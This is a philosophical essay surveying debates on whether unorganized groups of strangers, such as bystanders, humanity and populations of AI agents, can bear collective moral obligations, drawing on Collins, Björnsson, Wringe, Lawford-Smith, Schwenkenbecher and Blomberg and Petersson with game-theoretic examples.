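Wringe argues against the agency requirement in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. He contends that "ought implies can" shows at most that the bearer of a duty must be a *potential* agent. He compares the group to a borrower with no cash, who is still obliged to repay her loan today if she can get the money from the bank. In the same way, the four bystanders can already have an obligation to divert the raft because they can now become a group that is able to do it. One objection is that only an agent can make itself into an agent. Wringe replies that if this were true, no group agent could ever have come into existence. The individuals create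 the group agent through what each of them does.

More recently, Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, approaches the same conclusion by considering how people feel after a harm. When people could have prevented a harm by acting together, it can be appropriate for them to feel a kind of collective regret, even if no agent at the time could have prevented it, as long as they could have formed a suitable one. He takes this to suggest that the unformed group had an obligation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people can also feel collective regret about a loss they had no duty to prevent.

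Björnsson argues against such views that an unformed group has no beliefs of its own and no self to exercise control. Philosophers usually explain an agent's self-control by something that does the controlling, such as the agent's values, higher-order plans or conception of itself. Only the individual bystanders have these.

In the loan example, the borrower who walks to the bank is the same person who owes the money, and she knows about the debt and controls where she walks. Before the bystanders organize, they don't form a single agent that could owe the duty, know about it and control the steps toward meeting it.

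Wringe could reply with a point he made against a different argument for the agency requirement. He grants that a claim about an obligation makes sense only if we can address it to someone whose conduct it might affect, but he denies that the addressee must be the one who has the obligation. If young children at the theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, we address the demand to their parents. The parents' duty is to make sure the children behave, which is different from keeping quiet themselves. Similarly, we address an unformed group's obligation to its members, who acquire duties to do things suitably related to fulfilling it. Wringe considers the view that the German people in 1945 had a responsibility to hold Nazi officials legally liable. No individual German could do that, and no collective agent existed that could, but individuals could help to set up a state with a just legal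 system.

This partly answers Björnsson's objection, since the members have the beliefs and the self-control. But it also means that the members do everything the obligation requires, which makes it harder to say what the group's obligation adds. Wringe answers that the group's obligation explains why the members have theirs, while Björnsson thinks the members' obligations explain the group's. This disagreement makes no practical difference to a bystander with a few seconds to decide.

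### "We" as humanity or the affluent

Isaacs wants her account to cover much larger groups. She thinks affluent Westerners can be a putative group with a task, though she does not think it helpful to blame them as a group for global poverty. They came together to help the victims of the 2004 tsunami and, a year later, of Hurricane Katrina. She supposes that if affluent North Americans gave a percentage of their wealth to humanitarian organizations, there would be much less poverty, disease and hunger. We can identify both the group and the action, even if it may be unclear who all the members are. Wringe, who defends duties for humanity as a whole, argues that we can't show by reasoning alone that humanity is unable to organize itself, but he leaves open whether doing so would be good.

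Collins argues that such populations have no duties because they can't make decisions. Lawford-Smith agrees, and argued in 2015 that claims about what "we" must do also have a practical fault, because individuals can rarely learn from them what they themselves should do. In her example, a broken-down car will start only if three friends push it, but two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if all three pushed, but the third friend has no duty to push alone.

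Lawford-Smith allows two exceptions. The first is when success depends on everyone. If a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer objects, then every customer can infer what to do from "the customers should not complain". The second is when each contribution does some good by itself, as when every donation pays for more mosquito nets. Many large problems fit neither exception. Stopping climate change doesn't require every person to act, and one person's cut in emissions may achieve nothing. Lawford-Smith adds that if we worked out what humanity ideally ought to do and divided it into roles, the roles would look nothing like what people come up with on their own.

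Lawford-Smith's argument weakens Isaacs's main example. Each gift to a humanitarian organization helps, so a donor can see what to do without thinking about affluent North Americans as a group. Even the tsunami comparison holds only sometimes. She notes that after some disasters the relief organizations have enough money but can't reach the victims, so it isn't better for more people to donate.

The car case is a more direct problem for Isaacs, because it meets her clarity condition. Anyone can see who should push and what they should do, but the third friend lacks two willing partners. Isaacs could say that the friend should still try to persuade them, and this seems right, at least until they have clearly refused. After that, the friend can do nothing to bring about the collective solution, even though it is clear.

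Lawford-Smith admits that her position has a drawback. If twenty witnesses let a man beat someone to death, she can lament the death and blame each of them for not signalling a willingness to help, but she will not call the suffering avoidable, because no agent had control over it. This is hard to accept when a few of the witnesses could easily have stopped him. Her argument is more persuasive about humanity than about small groups like Isaacs's bystanders, who could coordinate just by shouting to each other.

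### Agents that do not know how many they are

A population of AI agents can be nearly as unorganized as humanity but have a much simpler task. Suppose thousands of AI agents write software for different users, and each has tested an update to a popular free package. At midnight the update will go out to hundreds of thousands of computers and erase their files. The registry that distributes the package will cancel the update if 500 different accounts report it. Each agent knows this and may file one report from its user's account, so it can't raise the total by starting copies of itself. It can protect its own user by refusing the update, but it can't contact the other agents and doesn't know how many there are.

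"We must stop this update" is a useful instruction because the action is clear and so is each agent's part, which is to file a report. There is no list of members, but any agent can tell whether it has tested the update. The case fits neither of Lawford-Smith's exceptions, since 499 reports achieve nothing and not every agent has to contribute. The instruction still works because filing a report takes almost no effort and extra reports do no harm, so even a modest chance of helping to make up the 500 is enough reason for an agent to file one.

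The case also shows that Wringe's test may be stricter than necessary. These agents can't become a group agent before midnight because they have no way to contact one another. But they can still stop the update if enough of them each file a report.

Now suppose that the registry's system fails if it receives more than 1,000 reports, in which case the update goes out. The collective solution is still simply that between 500 and 1,000 agents report, but an individual agent can no longer work out its own part without knowing how many agents there are. If there are 600 agents, at least five in six must report, and if there are 4,000, no more than one in four may. An agent that knew there were 4,000 could report with a probability of three in sixteen. If all of them did this independently, about 750 reports would arrive, and the total would almost certainly fall within the limits. With 600 agents,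 the same rule would produce only about 113 reports, and no single probability works for both populations.

This puts numbers on Schulz's point about dividing the work. A fair rule for choosing who reports is not enough if applying it requires a count that nobody has. The group's vague boundaries, which did little harm when every agent had the same task, now matter a great deal because some agents will finish and shut down before midnight, while users will start others at eleven. Agents that run on the same model may well reason alike, so that nearly all or nearly none of them report, unless their developers have given them a way to choose at random.

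A running total on the registry's website would solve most of this. Each agent would pick a random time before midnight, check the total then, and report only if it was below 500. The reports would reach 500 late in the evening with 600 agents and early on with 4,000, so no agent would need to know how many others there were. Lawford-Smith recommends that people become more responsive to one another in roughly this way, by noticing what others are doing and adjusting their own actions to fit. She also recommends building organized groups before anyone needs them. The registry is already such a group and could publish the total today.

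## Collins's drowning swimmer and the duties of each bystander

In her 2019 book *Group Duties*, Stephanie Collins also applies her distinction between abilities and duties to small groups of strangers. Her main example is a swimmer drowning off a beach, whom the sunbathers could save together but not alone. We might say of the sunbathers, "They ought to save him." Collins thinks that, taken literally, this assigns a duty to the kind of thing that cannot have one. But she thinks each sunbather still has a duty of her own to act in response to the others so that the swimmer gets back to shore.

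### Three kinds of group on a beach

The book's opening chapter, *The Tripartite Model* (2019), divides groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. A *collective* consists of agents united under a group decision-making procedure that they operate more or less rationally and that can take account of moral considerations. The members of a *coalition* have no such procedure, but they all openly hold the same goal, and each is disposed to respond to the others in pursuing it. Any other set of agents is a *combination*. In Collins's examples, the United Kingdom is a collective, conservatives are a coalition, and the international community is a combination.

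One beach may have all of these. Sunbathers who arrived separately are a combination. If they notice the swimmer and can see from each other's faces that they all want him saved, they may become a coalition. Three friends who came together are probably a collective already, because they have been deciding where to put their towels and have lunch by talking until everyone agrees. Of these, only the friends could have a duty as a group.

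Collins sets three conditions for being united under a procedure. First, each member must be committed, at least tacitly, to abide by its results, although she may sometimes override that commitment. Second, the group's beliefs and preferences must derive from what the members do, but the group must reach decisions differently from any member deciding for herself. Third, the members must carry out the decisions through actions that count as the group's as well as their own. The friends meet all three conditions. Laura would like sushi, but she joins the consensus on burgers. The friends might settle on pizza when none of them wants it, because each wrongly thinks the others do. Any explanation of why each of them is walking to the pizza place would have to mention what the group decided.

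A collective can meet these conditions even if it lasts only a few minutes or has a dictator. Members of a coalition must share a goal, though they don't have to know who the other members are. Two tennis players would both say that they want to win the match, but their goals are incompatible because each wants to beat the other. Bankers who each want their own bank to survive are not a coalition either.

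### Sorting populations of AI agents

Suppose that AI agents can have goals and duties, and that thousands of them are searching the web for cheap flights, each for a different user. They are a combination, even if they all run on the same model with the same instructions, because each has the goal of finding the cheapest seat for *its own* user. The agents that tested a destructive software update are also a combination if each aims only to protect its own user's files. They would become a coalition if their developers gave them all the goal of keeping such updates off everyone's computers, and each agent knew that the others had this goal.

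An orchestrated team, in which a lead agent divides a task among other agents, looks like a collective with a dictator. Whether it is one depends on what the other agents can do. According to Gendreau's (2020) review, Collins requires members of such a group to have some input into the procedure, at least by being able to leave. An agent that receives a task, returns a result and shuts down may have no such option. The team comes closer to being a collective if its members can refuse a task or object to a plan, and the lead agent takes their refusals and objections into account. At least one member must also be able to use its role to attend to moral considerations.

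Gendreau also wonders how much members must know about a procedure to be committed to it. She imagines a leader who sincerely governs for the group but makes decisions by rolling dice. A member who knows about the dice and stays is in a very different position from one who would leave if she found out. This problem is probably common in AI teams, since a lead agent's instructions may be hidden from the agents working for it.

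Collins's conditions require us to know how a group works inside. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on behavior. Several systems form one agent if a model that treats them as a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts what they do, including what they would do if someone changed part of the system. The paper's first example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward, but the paper proves that a simple program of this kind behaves just like a single agent that aims at it.

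They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. Each citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. They lowered the citizens' appetite for pollution (*a*), as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this reduced the errors by 88.6% when each country took the median vote, but increased them by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Under a third system, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and then maximizes the citizens' total utility, the errors fell by 95.0%, but success was guaranteed in principle because a sum of such utilities has the same form as a single one. The result for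 median voting is therefore better evidence that the method can detect unity that nobody has built into the equations.

The paper also proves that a system is not an agent in any interesting sense if, roughly, every part would keep following the same policy however the rest of the system changed. This assumes that the description of the whole system keeps all the information on which its decisions depend. For example, if the agents that tested the update would follow the same reporting rule even after the registry changed how it counts reports, they would not form an agent, however well coordinated their reports looked.

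Engineers could try this on an orchestrated team by changing the team's goal or disabling one member, then checking whether the others adjust as a single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues have suggested applying their framework to language-model agents but have not yet done so. Passing the test would not make a team a collective in Collins's sense. A school of fish avoiding a predator may behave like one agent, but it cannot take account of moral considerations.

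### Why Collins thinks the sunbathers have no duty together

Collins first rejects six arguments for the view that combinations and coalitions can have duties. She admits that this produces only a stalemate, since showing that an argument fails does not show that its conclusion is false. To break the stalemate, she offers what *Precis of Group Duties*, her summary of the book for a 2020 symposium, calls the Decision Argument:

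1. Whatever can bear duties is able to make decisions.
2. A group that is not an agent is unable to make decisions.
3. So a group that is not an agent cannot bear duties.

She supports premise 1 with a second argument, the Moral Worth Argument:

1. Anyone who fulfills a duty gains moral worth, meaning that she deserves praise.
2. To gain moral worth, she must have acted from motives that match what makes the act right.
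3. Anyone who acts from such motives has made a decision.
4. So anyone who fulfills a duty has made a decision.
5. Whatever bears a duty must be able to fulfill one.
6. So whatever can bear duties is able to make decisions.

To "fulfill" a duty here is to do what it requires for a reason connected to why it is required. Someone who returns a lost wallet only because a police officer is watching does what duty requires but doesn't fulfill her duty. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, her reply to the symposium, Collins explains that Premise 5 requires a bearer of duties to be able to make decisions that are sensitive to some duty or other, but not to every duty it has. Her evidence is that this ability seems to best explain why most adults have duties while dogs and babies do not.

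### Björnsson's human chain

Björnsson argues against premise 3 of the Moral Worth Argument in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, from the same symposium. In his example, a woman named Fara is absorbed in her favorite project but notices that Jakob is in distress and begins to wonder how she can help. On another occasion, a stranger leaves a wallet on the seat next to her, and although she is destitute, it never occurs to her to keep it. Her motives match what makes her conduct right, since she cares about other people, but she never decided, in the ordinary sense, to notice Jakob or to leave the money alone.

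Collins could count these as decisions by using the word in a thin sense, and she does allow decisions to be tacit or unconscious. But Björnsson argues that strangers can make decisions in that sense too. In his version of the beach rescue, one stranger starts toward the swimmer despite the offshore current. Others follow, each coordinating with whoever is nearest, until they form a human chain. They save the swimmer and all get back safely without ever committing to a procedure. If Fara made a decision, it is hard to see why the people in the chain didn't make one together. So premise 3 is doubtful if "decision" has its ordinary sense, and if it has the thin sense, the premise no longer helps to show that strangers cannot have duties.

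Collins replies that Fara deserves moral praise only if she made some relevant decision earlier in life, such as deciding to become a considerate person. Otherwise we may admire her but shouldn't praise her. Many readers will find this too strict, because it denies moral praise to people who have always been kind without trying to be. Collins's answer about the human chain is better. A decision creates intentions, governs what the decider does next, and belongs with the decider's other beliefs and preferences. The chain has no intentions, beliefs or preferences apart from those of the people in it. It did produce an outcome, but that doesn't show it made a decision, since things that can't decide, such as the weather, also produce outcomes.

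Björnsson also objects that the strangers are plainly *able* to decide as a group, since they need only agree to a plan that one of them suggests. Collins's own test of a group's ability seems to support him. Roughly, a group can produce an outcome if each member can contribute and if enough members' contributions would together reliably bring it about. By this test, the strangers can produce a group decision just as they can produce a rescue. Requiring that a group be able to decide immediately doesn't answer the objection, because some parliaments take years to decide and the strangers might need only seconds.

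Collins answers that she meant a standing ability, one that a group has before needing it. Strangers can acquire this ability by becoming a collective, and only then can they have a duty as a group. An ability they could acquire in seconds doesn't count, she argues, because decisions require a mental life, which the strangers do not yet have as a group. That reason is very close to the claim that only agents can have duties, which the Decision Argument was supposed to establish. The argument explains why the agency requirement is attractive, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects it.

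### Thinking as "we", and the trained dog

Olle Blomberg, another contributor to the symposium, looks for the group's decision in its members' reasoning. Each sunbather can ask what would be best for the group to do and then what her own part would be, which philosophers call we-reasoning. If they all reason this way, they can use "You ought to rescue the swimmer", said to all of them at once, to decide what to do. Duties are supposed to guide decisions in this way, so it seems that the sunbathers can share a duty to rescue the swimmer.

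Collins replies that she could also deliberate from her dog's point of view about what it ought to do. Her decision might then depend on the dog's supposed duty, but this wouldn't show that the dog has one. The comparison is imperfect because the dog takes no part in Collins's deliberation, while each sunbather belongs to the "we" she is thinking about and can do her share of what it ought to do. Still, Collins is right that only individuals do the deciding, so we-reasoning alone doesn't give the group beliefs or desires of its own.

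Blomberg also asks why the ability to make decisions should be what separates most adults from dogs and babies, and suggests that the difference may instead be responsiveness to moral reasons. Collins thinks that, unless responsiveness involves decisions, a trained dog would qualify, because a dog taught to be gentle responds to moral reasons, though only to get treats or approval. But one could equally say that the dog responds to treats and not to moral reasons, since another owner could have used the same treats to teach it to bite. If so, Blomberg's criterion excludes the dog without requiring the ability to make decisions.

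The trained dog is a useful comparison for AI agents because developers also train them with rewards. If a storage agent releases power only because its training rewarded that behavior, on Collins's view it has done what duty would require without fulfilling a duty. If it could never act for a better reason, it has no duties. But training with rewards doesn't rule out acting for moral reasons, since parents use approval to teach children, who later come to act for such reasons. We need to know why the agent acts as it does now, and we can't learn that by watching it release power.

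### Coordination duties

Collins therefore replaces the group's duty with individual duties, which she calls *coordination duties*. A member has one when the outcome is morally important, the group can produce it, no other group is better placed to do so, and the group would produce it if all its members did their coordination duties. The sunbathers have coordination duties if no lifeguards are around, but not if a team of lifeguards is already running toward the water.

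A coordination duty requires each bystander to be "responsive", which for Collins means acting on other people so that they will respond to reasons they have. Someone who points to the swimmer and shouts is being responsive in this sense, but someone who only watches the others and adjusts to them, such as by waiting to see whether anyone else goes in, is not.

Some coordination duties are *responsiveness duties*, which require members to respond directly to each other for the sake of the outcome, as the people in Björnsson's chain did. Others are *collectivization duties*, which require steps toward forming a collective that can produce the outcome. Collins introduced these in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) to explain who has a duty when only a collective could do what is needed and none exists. Suppose the swimmer has disappeared in fog and twenty people have to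 search different stretches of water. They may need someone to assign the stretches and keep track of who has reported back. Once they accept such an arrangement, they are a collective and can have a duty to find him, and each member then has a duty to use her role in the search. A poor swimmer's role might be to stay on the beach and call for help.

By 2019, Collins was treating collectivization as only one way of coordinating. This seems right, because if three people can wade out and grab the swimmer without a leader, they should not spend time choosing one.

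The type of group people belong to also affects what they may assume about each other. Members of a coalition know that they share a goal, so each should presume that the others will do their parts in the best plan for reaching it. In a combination, each member has to work out what the others are likely to do. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, would rather start from what the people involved can know than from a fixed list of group types. She describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane fell badly, and she and the third rider, Alice, stopped to help. Collins replies that the type of group helps to determine what its members can expect. Once the two riders have exchanged worried glances and stopped, each can rely on the other to want Jane looked after.

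That reply works for the trail ride mainly because the glances are evidence about what Alice wants. Collins's types are more useful in larger groups. Many people know that they share the aim of living comfortably, and they keep pursuing it after a problem such as climate change has become obvious. Collins thinks someone who wants to help should then assume the others will carry on as before, and do the best she can given that.

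### The duty to signal

If nobody can help alone, a sunbather may have nothing useful to do until she knows whether the others will join her. Collins says that in this case she should do what she can, without unreasonable sacrifice, to give the others good reason to believe that she will do her part if they do theirs.

Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, explains the value of such signals with a game called the stag hunt. Each of two hunters can hunt stags or rabbits. If both hunt stags, each gains 5 units of wellbeing. A rabbit hunter gains 3 whatever the other does, and someone who hunts stags alone gains nothing. The totals for the pair are as follows:

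| | Other hunts stags | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stags** | 10 | 3 |
| **You hunt rabbits** | 3 | 6 |

Suppose both hunters care only about the total, and let *p* be the probability you assign to the other hunting stags. Hunting stags yields an expected total of 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and hunting rabbits yields 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*). So you should hunt stags if *p* is greater than 0.3. (Collins gives a threshold of about 0.41, but that doesn't follow from these payoffs.) A hunter who cared only about her own share would need *p* to be greater than 0.6, because she would expect 5*p* from hunting stags and 3 from hunting rabbits.

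So two well-meaning hunters can both reasonably hunt rabbits if each has good evidence that the other will. Regan's principle of cooperating with whoever else is cooperating would avoid this, but he doesn't explain how cooperators would recognize each other. Signals are meant to help them do so by raising *p* for both hunters.

Collins doubts that a single announcement is enough to show willingness. She writes about people who want to do as much good as possible, some of whom fund small improvements while others press for systemic change. If one of them posts that she'll push for systemic change if everyone else does, then goes back to what she was doing, the others have little reason to believe her. A convincing signal is persistent and matches the person's behavior. A bystander on a beach has no time to be persistent, but she makes her willingness fairly clear if she wades in up to her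 waist and calls for two others.

### Whether the group's duty comes back

Collins says that when people attribute a duty to a group of strangers, we should understand them as attributing coordination duties to its members. Björnsson objects that the strangers then do have a duty in the sense the speaker intends, because "They ought to save the swimmer" is true whenever the members have the right coordination duties. He adds that these duties aren't purely individual, because the members have them only if the *group* can save the swimmer and is best placed to do it.

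Collins answers that her reinterpretation rejects the speaker's intended claim about the group because that claim is mistaken. The nearest true claim is that each stranger has coordination duties. This reply is consistent, but it makes the disagreement smaller than it first seemed. The two philosophers agree on what the strangers can do together, and they agree that facts about the group help explain what each stranger owes. They disagree about whether to call the resulting pattern of individual duties a duty of the group. Collins also allows that some attitudes toward such groups may be appropriate after a failure, as long as they don't amount to blame.

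Björnsson also describes cases in which the group seems to have a duty but its members have no coordination duties. In one, passengers are sitting quietly on a small ferry after a day's work, and the ferry would capsize if many of them moved sideways at the same time. They plausibly have a duty not to capsize it, but none of them needs to do anything in response to the others. Collins replies that the passengers do have coordination duties, which they perform without thinking by staying in their seats. This uses the word "coordination" very loosely, since each passenger would sit there whatever the others did.

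In another case, you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer, but only if all three of you joined in. Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, though you have no evidence of this. Björnsson thinks that the three of you ought to save the swimmer but that you have no duty to signal your willingness to help, because it would be odd to regret keeping quiet if you later learned that Kim and Jo would have refused anyway. Collins replies that if signaling is any burden, the burden may be unreasonable when signaling can achieve nothing. If it is no burden at all, Collins thinks you should signal, because Kim and Jo would then know that the failure was theirs alone.

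That is some reason to signal, but it has nothing to do with saving the swimmer, which was the point of coordination duties. Collins and Björnsson can't use the simpler explanation that you should signal because, for all you know, the other bystanders might join you. They are discussing what you ought to do given all the facts, including those you could not know.

### What each storage agent must do

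The three storage agents differ from Kim and Jo in one helpful way, which is that posting on the status page costs almost nothing. If we treat them as moral agents, Collins's account gives A something like these instructions:

1. *Check.* Confirm that the hospital will lose power, that two stores are enough to prevent it, and that A has the charge and the authority to help. Find out whether anyone is better placed. If the grid operator can restore the supply in time, A has no coordination duty.
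2. *Signal.* Post an offer, such as "Store A will release power at minute four if one other store confirms." Keep the post up to date so that B and C can see that it still holds.
3. *Respond.* Read what B and C post. If B hasn't acknowledged the alert, draw its attention to it. If B has made a similar offer, confirm, because two agents that have each promised to act once the other confirms could wait until the power fails.
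4. *Organize only if needed.* When any two stores will do, a confirmed offer is enough. If the stores have to start in a particular order and the agents disagree about it, propose a rule for choosing and follow the result.
5. *Act.* Release power at the agreed time, without waiting for a third store.

A may have to act on less than a firm commitment. Suppose that keeping the hospital supplied is worth 100 units and a wasted release loses 2. A's release makes the difference if exactly one other store also releases power. If the probability of this is *p*, releasing is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 2, so a 3% chance would be enough. With these stakes, even a weak signal can matter if the other agents have some reason to believe it.

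In the variant where none of the three agents is willing to help, each clearly breaks its duty to signal on Collins's account, since it could have posted an offer without giving anything up. A conditional duty to release power whenever that would make the difference could not identify a wrong there, because nobody broke it. If only A is willing, A has done its duty once it has posted its offer and B and C have clearly refused, while B and C have failed in theirs. This still doesn't answer Schmid's complaint that failing to make an offer is a different wrong from letting the hospital lose power.

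If A, B and C are all willing to release power, one of them has to hold back or its charge will be wasted. Collins considers an emergency that needs only two of the three people present. If it is clear which two should help, they ought to act and the third ought to stay out of the way. If it isn't clear, each has a duty to act until enough people are acting, and then the rest should keep clear. So once B and C are releasing power, A no longer has a duty to release its own. A should still watch the status page, because if C's battery fails, too few stores will be releasing power and A will have the duty again. A's duty ends for good when the hospital has a secure supply or A can no longer help provide one.

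## Two rescuers who must choose without speaking

Under Collins's coordination duties, a bystander who can't help alone should usually begin by signaling that she is willing. Sometimes she has no way to signal. Blomberg and Petersson (2020), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, use such a case to argue that an unstructured group can have an obligation if its members can think about what they should do together.

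### The burning building

A fire has trapped three children, two of them in one room and the third in another room some distance away. Two neighbors, Alessandro and Olivier, see each other approaching from opposite sides. Alessandro has time to reach either room, but the rescue succeeds only if Olivier heads straight for the same room with his fire extinguisher. Neither man runs a significant risk. Each knows all this and knows that the other knows it. In a longer paper with the same title, Blomberg and Petersson add that the two rescuers cannot communicate. (The longer paper also changes their names and puts the two children in the second room.)

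If the two children are in the first room, the numbers saved are as follows:

| | Olivier goes to the first room | Olivier goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Alessandro goes to the first room** | 2 | 0 |
| **Alessandro goes to the second room** | 0 | 1 |

Most people would tell the two men that they must save the two children. This is surprisingly hard to derive from *best-reply reasoning*, in which each agent does what is best given what he expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that Olivier goes to the first room. If Alessandro goes there, they save an expected 2*p* children. If he goes to the second room, they save an expected 1 − *p*. The first room is better only if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3. If Alessandro thinks the probability is only 1/5, he should go to the second room, where they save an expected 0.8 children instead of 0.4.

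Olivier is in the same position. What he should do depends on what he expects Alessandro to do, and Alessandro is trying to predict Olivier. Both care only about how many children survive, so making them less selfish would not help. Game theorists call this situation Hi-Lo. It has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing only his own choice, and both agents prefer the same one.

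Blomberg and Petersson object to the suggestion that Alessandro, knowing nothing about Olivier's choice, should assume Olivier is equally likely to go to either room. On that assumption, Alessandro can expect to save one child by going to the first room and half a child by going to the second. They argue that even odds give bad advice in other games. In a stag hunt where a hare is worth 2 to each hunter and a shared stag 3, even odds give hunting stag an expected value of only 1.5, so two hunters who both use them will never hunt stags together. Also, if Alessandro knows that Olivier uses even odds too, he can predict that Olivier will go to the first room, so he can't keep believing that the odds are even.

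A defender could treat the even odds as a first guess and discard them once the men have used them to choose a room. But the result would then depend on the guess. If both men started from *p* = 1/4, the same procedure would send them both to the second room, and each would correctly predict that the other was going there.

Another suggestion is that the first room stands out. Blomberg and Petersson answer that the second room does too, because it offers the worse of the two stable outcomes. They add that a tendency to pick what stands out may explain what people do without showing that it is rational. That is a fair point about rationality, but two real neighbors also know something about how people behave. If nearly everyone would run to the two children, each neighbor has good evidence that *p* is far above 1/3. Best-reply reasoning fails only when the agents know nothing about each other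 except that both are rational and want the same thing. Two AI agents from unfamiliar developers could be in that position.

### Starting from what "we" should do

A we-reasoner starts by comparing all four things the pair could do, as shown in the table. Going to the first room together saves the most children, so the we-reasoner concludes, "That is what *we* should do, and my part is to go to the first room." This reasoning doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

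The economist Michael Bacharach, whose account of team reasoning Blomberg and Petersson adopt, describes the change as a transformation of agency. Alessandro's preferences stay the same, but he now evaluates the pair's options as well as his own. Bacharach thinks that something in the situation triggers this change, rather than a decision, and that strong dependence on each other may be enough. Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested this idea, but they cite experiments in which people who talked face to face or learned that they shared a fate came to identify with a group and were more likely to act for it.

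We-reasoning does not remove the risk that the other person is thinking differently. Suppose Olivier goes to the first room if he we-reasons and to the second if he doesn't. Alessandro does better in the first room only if the probability that Olivier is we-reasoning is above 1/3. Blomberg and Petersson reply that members of a community are likely to share the tendency to think as a group, so a we-reasoner may be entitled to assume that the others will do their parts. That seems right for neighbors at a fire. But we-reasoning is then reliable only where people share a tendency to use it, and whether they do is an empirical question.

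### Schwenkenbecher's reasons to put the joint option first

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, bases the obligation itself on we-reasoning. On her account, several agents have a collective obligation to do something when only they together can do it and each has sufficient reason to rank it above their other options. The first step is *we-framing*, which is noticing what the group could do and including it among the options. The second is we-reasoning in a narrower sense, which is working out one's own part.

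She motivates this with an example of two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that the two can lift only together. As with the storage agents, neither breaks a duty to help by walking on if the other also walks on. Larger groups make the problem worse. In 2014, dozens of commuters in Perth tilted a train away from a man caught between it and the platform. Each could have reasoned, correctly, that her own push was unlikely to make the difference and that somebody else could replace her. If all of them had reasoned this way, nobody would have pushed. A we-reasoner starts from the fact that enough people pushing together would free the man, and looks for a way to make that happen.

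Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a collective obligation are sufficient ones. If each agent thinks conscientiously, she must have reason

1. to believe that the joint option is morally best,
2. to include it in her deliberation, and
3. to work out her own course of action from it, which she must also be able to do.

The agents must also be able to carry out the task together, and none may have an overriding duty or bear an undue burden. Schwenkenbecher limits her claims to *pro tanto* obligations, which count in favor of an action but can be outweighed by others.

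On this account, obligations depend on the evidence available to a conscientious person. If one hiker blamelessly fails to see that lifting the tree together would work, the two may not yet have a collective obligation. The other hiker can create that obligation by calling her over and explaining. This fits ordinary rescues, because people often start a joint effort by asking for help.

Schwenkenbecher also considers two people in separate rooms who can't communicate. Each has a red button, and if both press, a trapped person goes free. She thinks both must press, which is plausible, but best-reply reasoning gives the same answer. If pressing is harmless and requires no sacrifice, each should press as long as there is any chance that the other will. The burning building is a better test because running to the first room can be a mistake. If the other rescuer has gone to the second room, the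 third child dies as a result.

In *Joint Moral Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) had set stricter conditions for random groups. A joint duty required a concrete aim and a concrete group. Acting together had to be relatively easy, and it had to be clear what to do, who should do what, and when the task was finished. The duty could not demand a disproportionate sacrifice from anyone, and she weighed each person's sacrifice separately instead of adding them up. She also held that people who cannot communicate cannot act jointly and so cannot have a joint duty. That would have excluded Alessandro and Olivier, and the two people with the buttons.

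She was right to give up the last condition. Communication matters because it lets people learn what the task is and what to expect of each other, but sometimes they can learn this without it. Alessandro and Olivier have seen each other and know which rescue is better. Talking would teach them nothing more about the task, although a shout of "first room!" would still make each more confident about what the other will do.

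The earlier paper is still useful for working out what a joint duty requires of each member. A member must contribute unless she has good reason to think that too few others will help or that enough already are. In a rescue filmed in 2011, eight passers-by lifted a burning car off a motorcyclist after smaller groups had failed. On Schwenkenbecher's account, someone who walked away before she could tell whether enough people were lifting would have failed in her duty, even though the man lived.

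### Having the capacity without having to use it

Blomberg and Petersson think Schwenkenbecher requires too much. In their view, several moral agents ought to do something together if and only if it would bring about the best available outcome, they are jointly able to do it, and each has the capacity, in that situation, to see things from the group's point of view and reason about what the group should do. They need not have a duty, or even a reason, to use this capacity, but they must be able to recognize the joint action as an option.

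In one of their arguments, Blomberg and Petersson change the case so that Alessandro knows that Olivier is we-reasoning and that Olivier assumes the same of him. Alessandro can then predict that Olivier will go to the first room, and can work out by ordinary best-reply reasoning that he should go there too. They conclude that because Alessandro does not need we-reasoning, he has no obligation to use it, although the two men still ought to save the two children.

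Schwenkenbecher could answer that Alessandro has a reason to we-reason because it leads to the right room, and that he keeps this reason even though he could get there another way. This answer works if her conditions require only a reason to we-reason, but less well if they require a duty to do so, which is how Blomberg and Petersson read her. They also use cases in which each rescuer knows that the other will not help, which are harder for her account to handle.

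Blomberg and Petersson keep a role for we-reasoning because they think agents who could only ask "What ought I to do?" would have no collective obligations. Two such agents might save the children by luck, or because one saw where the other was running. Their individual duties would then explain everything, without any need for a shared obligation. They compare these agents with someone who can only ask what to do *now*. She might have a duty to feed a child now, but not a duty to bring the child up, because she couldn't grasp the reasons for such a long undertaking.

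An obligation may be fair even if it depends on a way of thinking that people cannot adopt at will. Blomberg and Petersson point out that promises are similar. Someone who has promised to do something next week must be able to remember it then. She can't directly control whether she will, but we still blame her if she forgets. She can write herself a reminder, and a person who knows that there are two ways to see a situation can similarly learn to switch between them.

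It is harder to say when people have the capacity *in a particular situation*. Blomberg and Petersson think that Held's subway passengers clearly have it, because they share a small space and can easily talk. People picked at random from the world's population do not, even if each can think as a member of a group in other circumstances. Between these extremes, Blomberg and Petersson can only list features that make the group perspective more likely. This may be all one can expect, but it leaves unsettled whether many scattered groups have the capacity.

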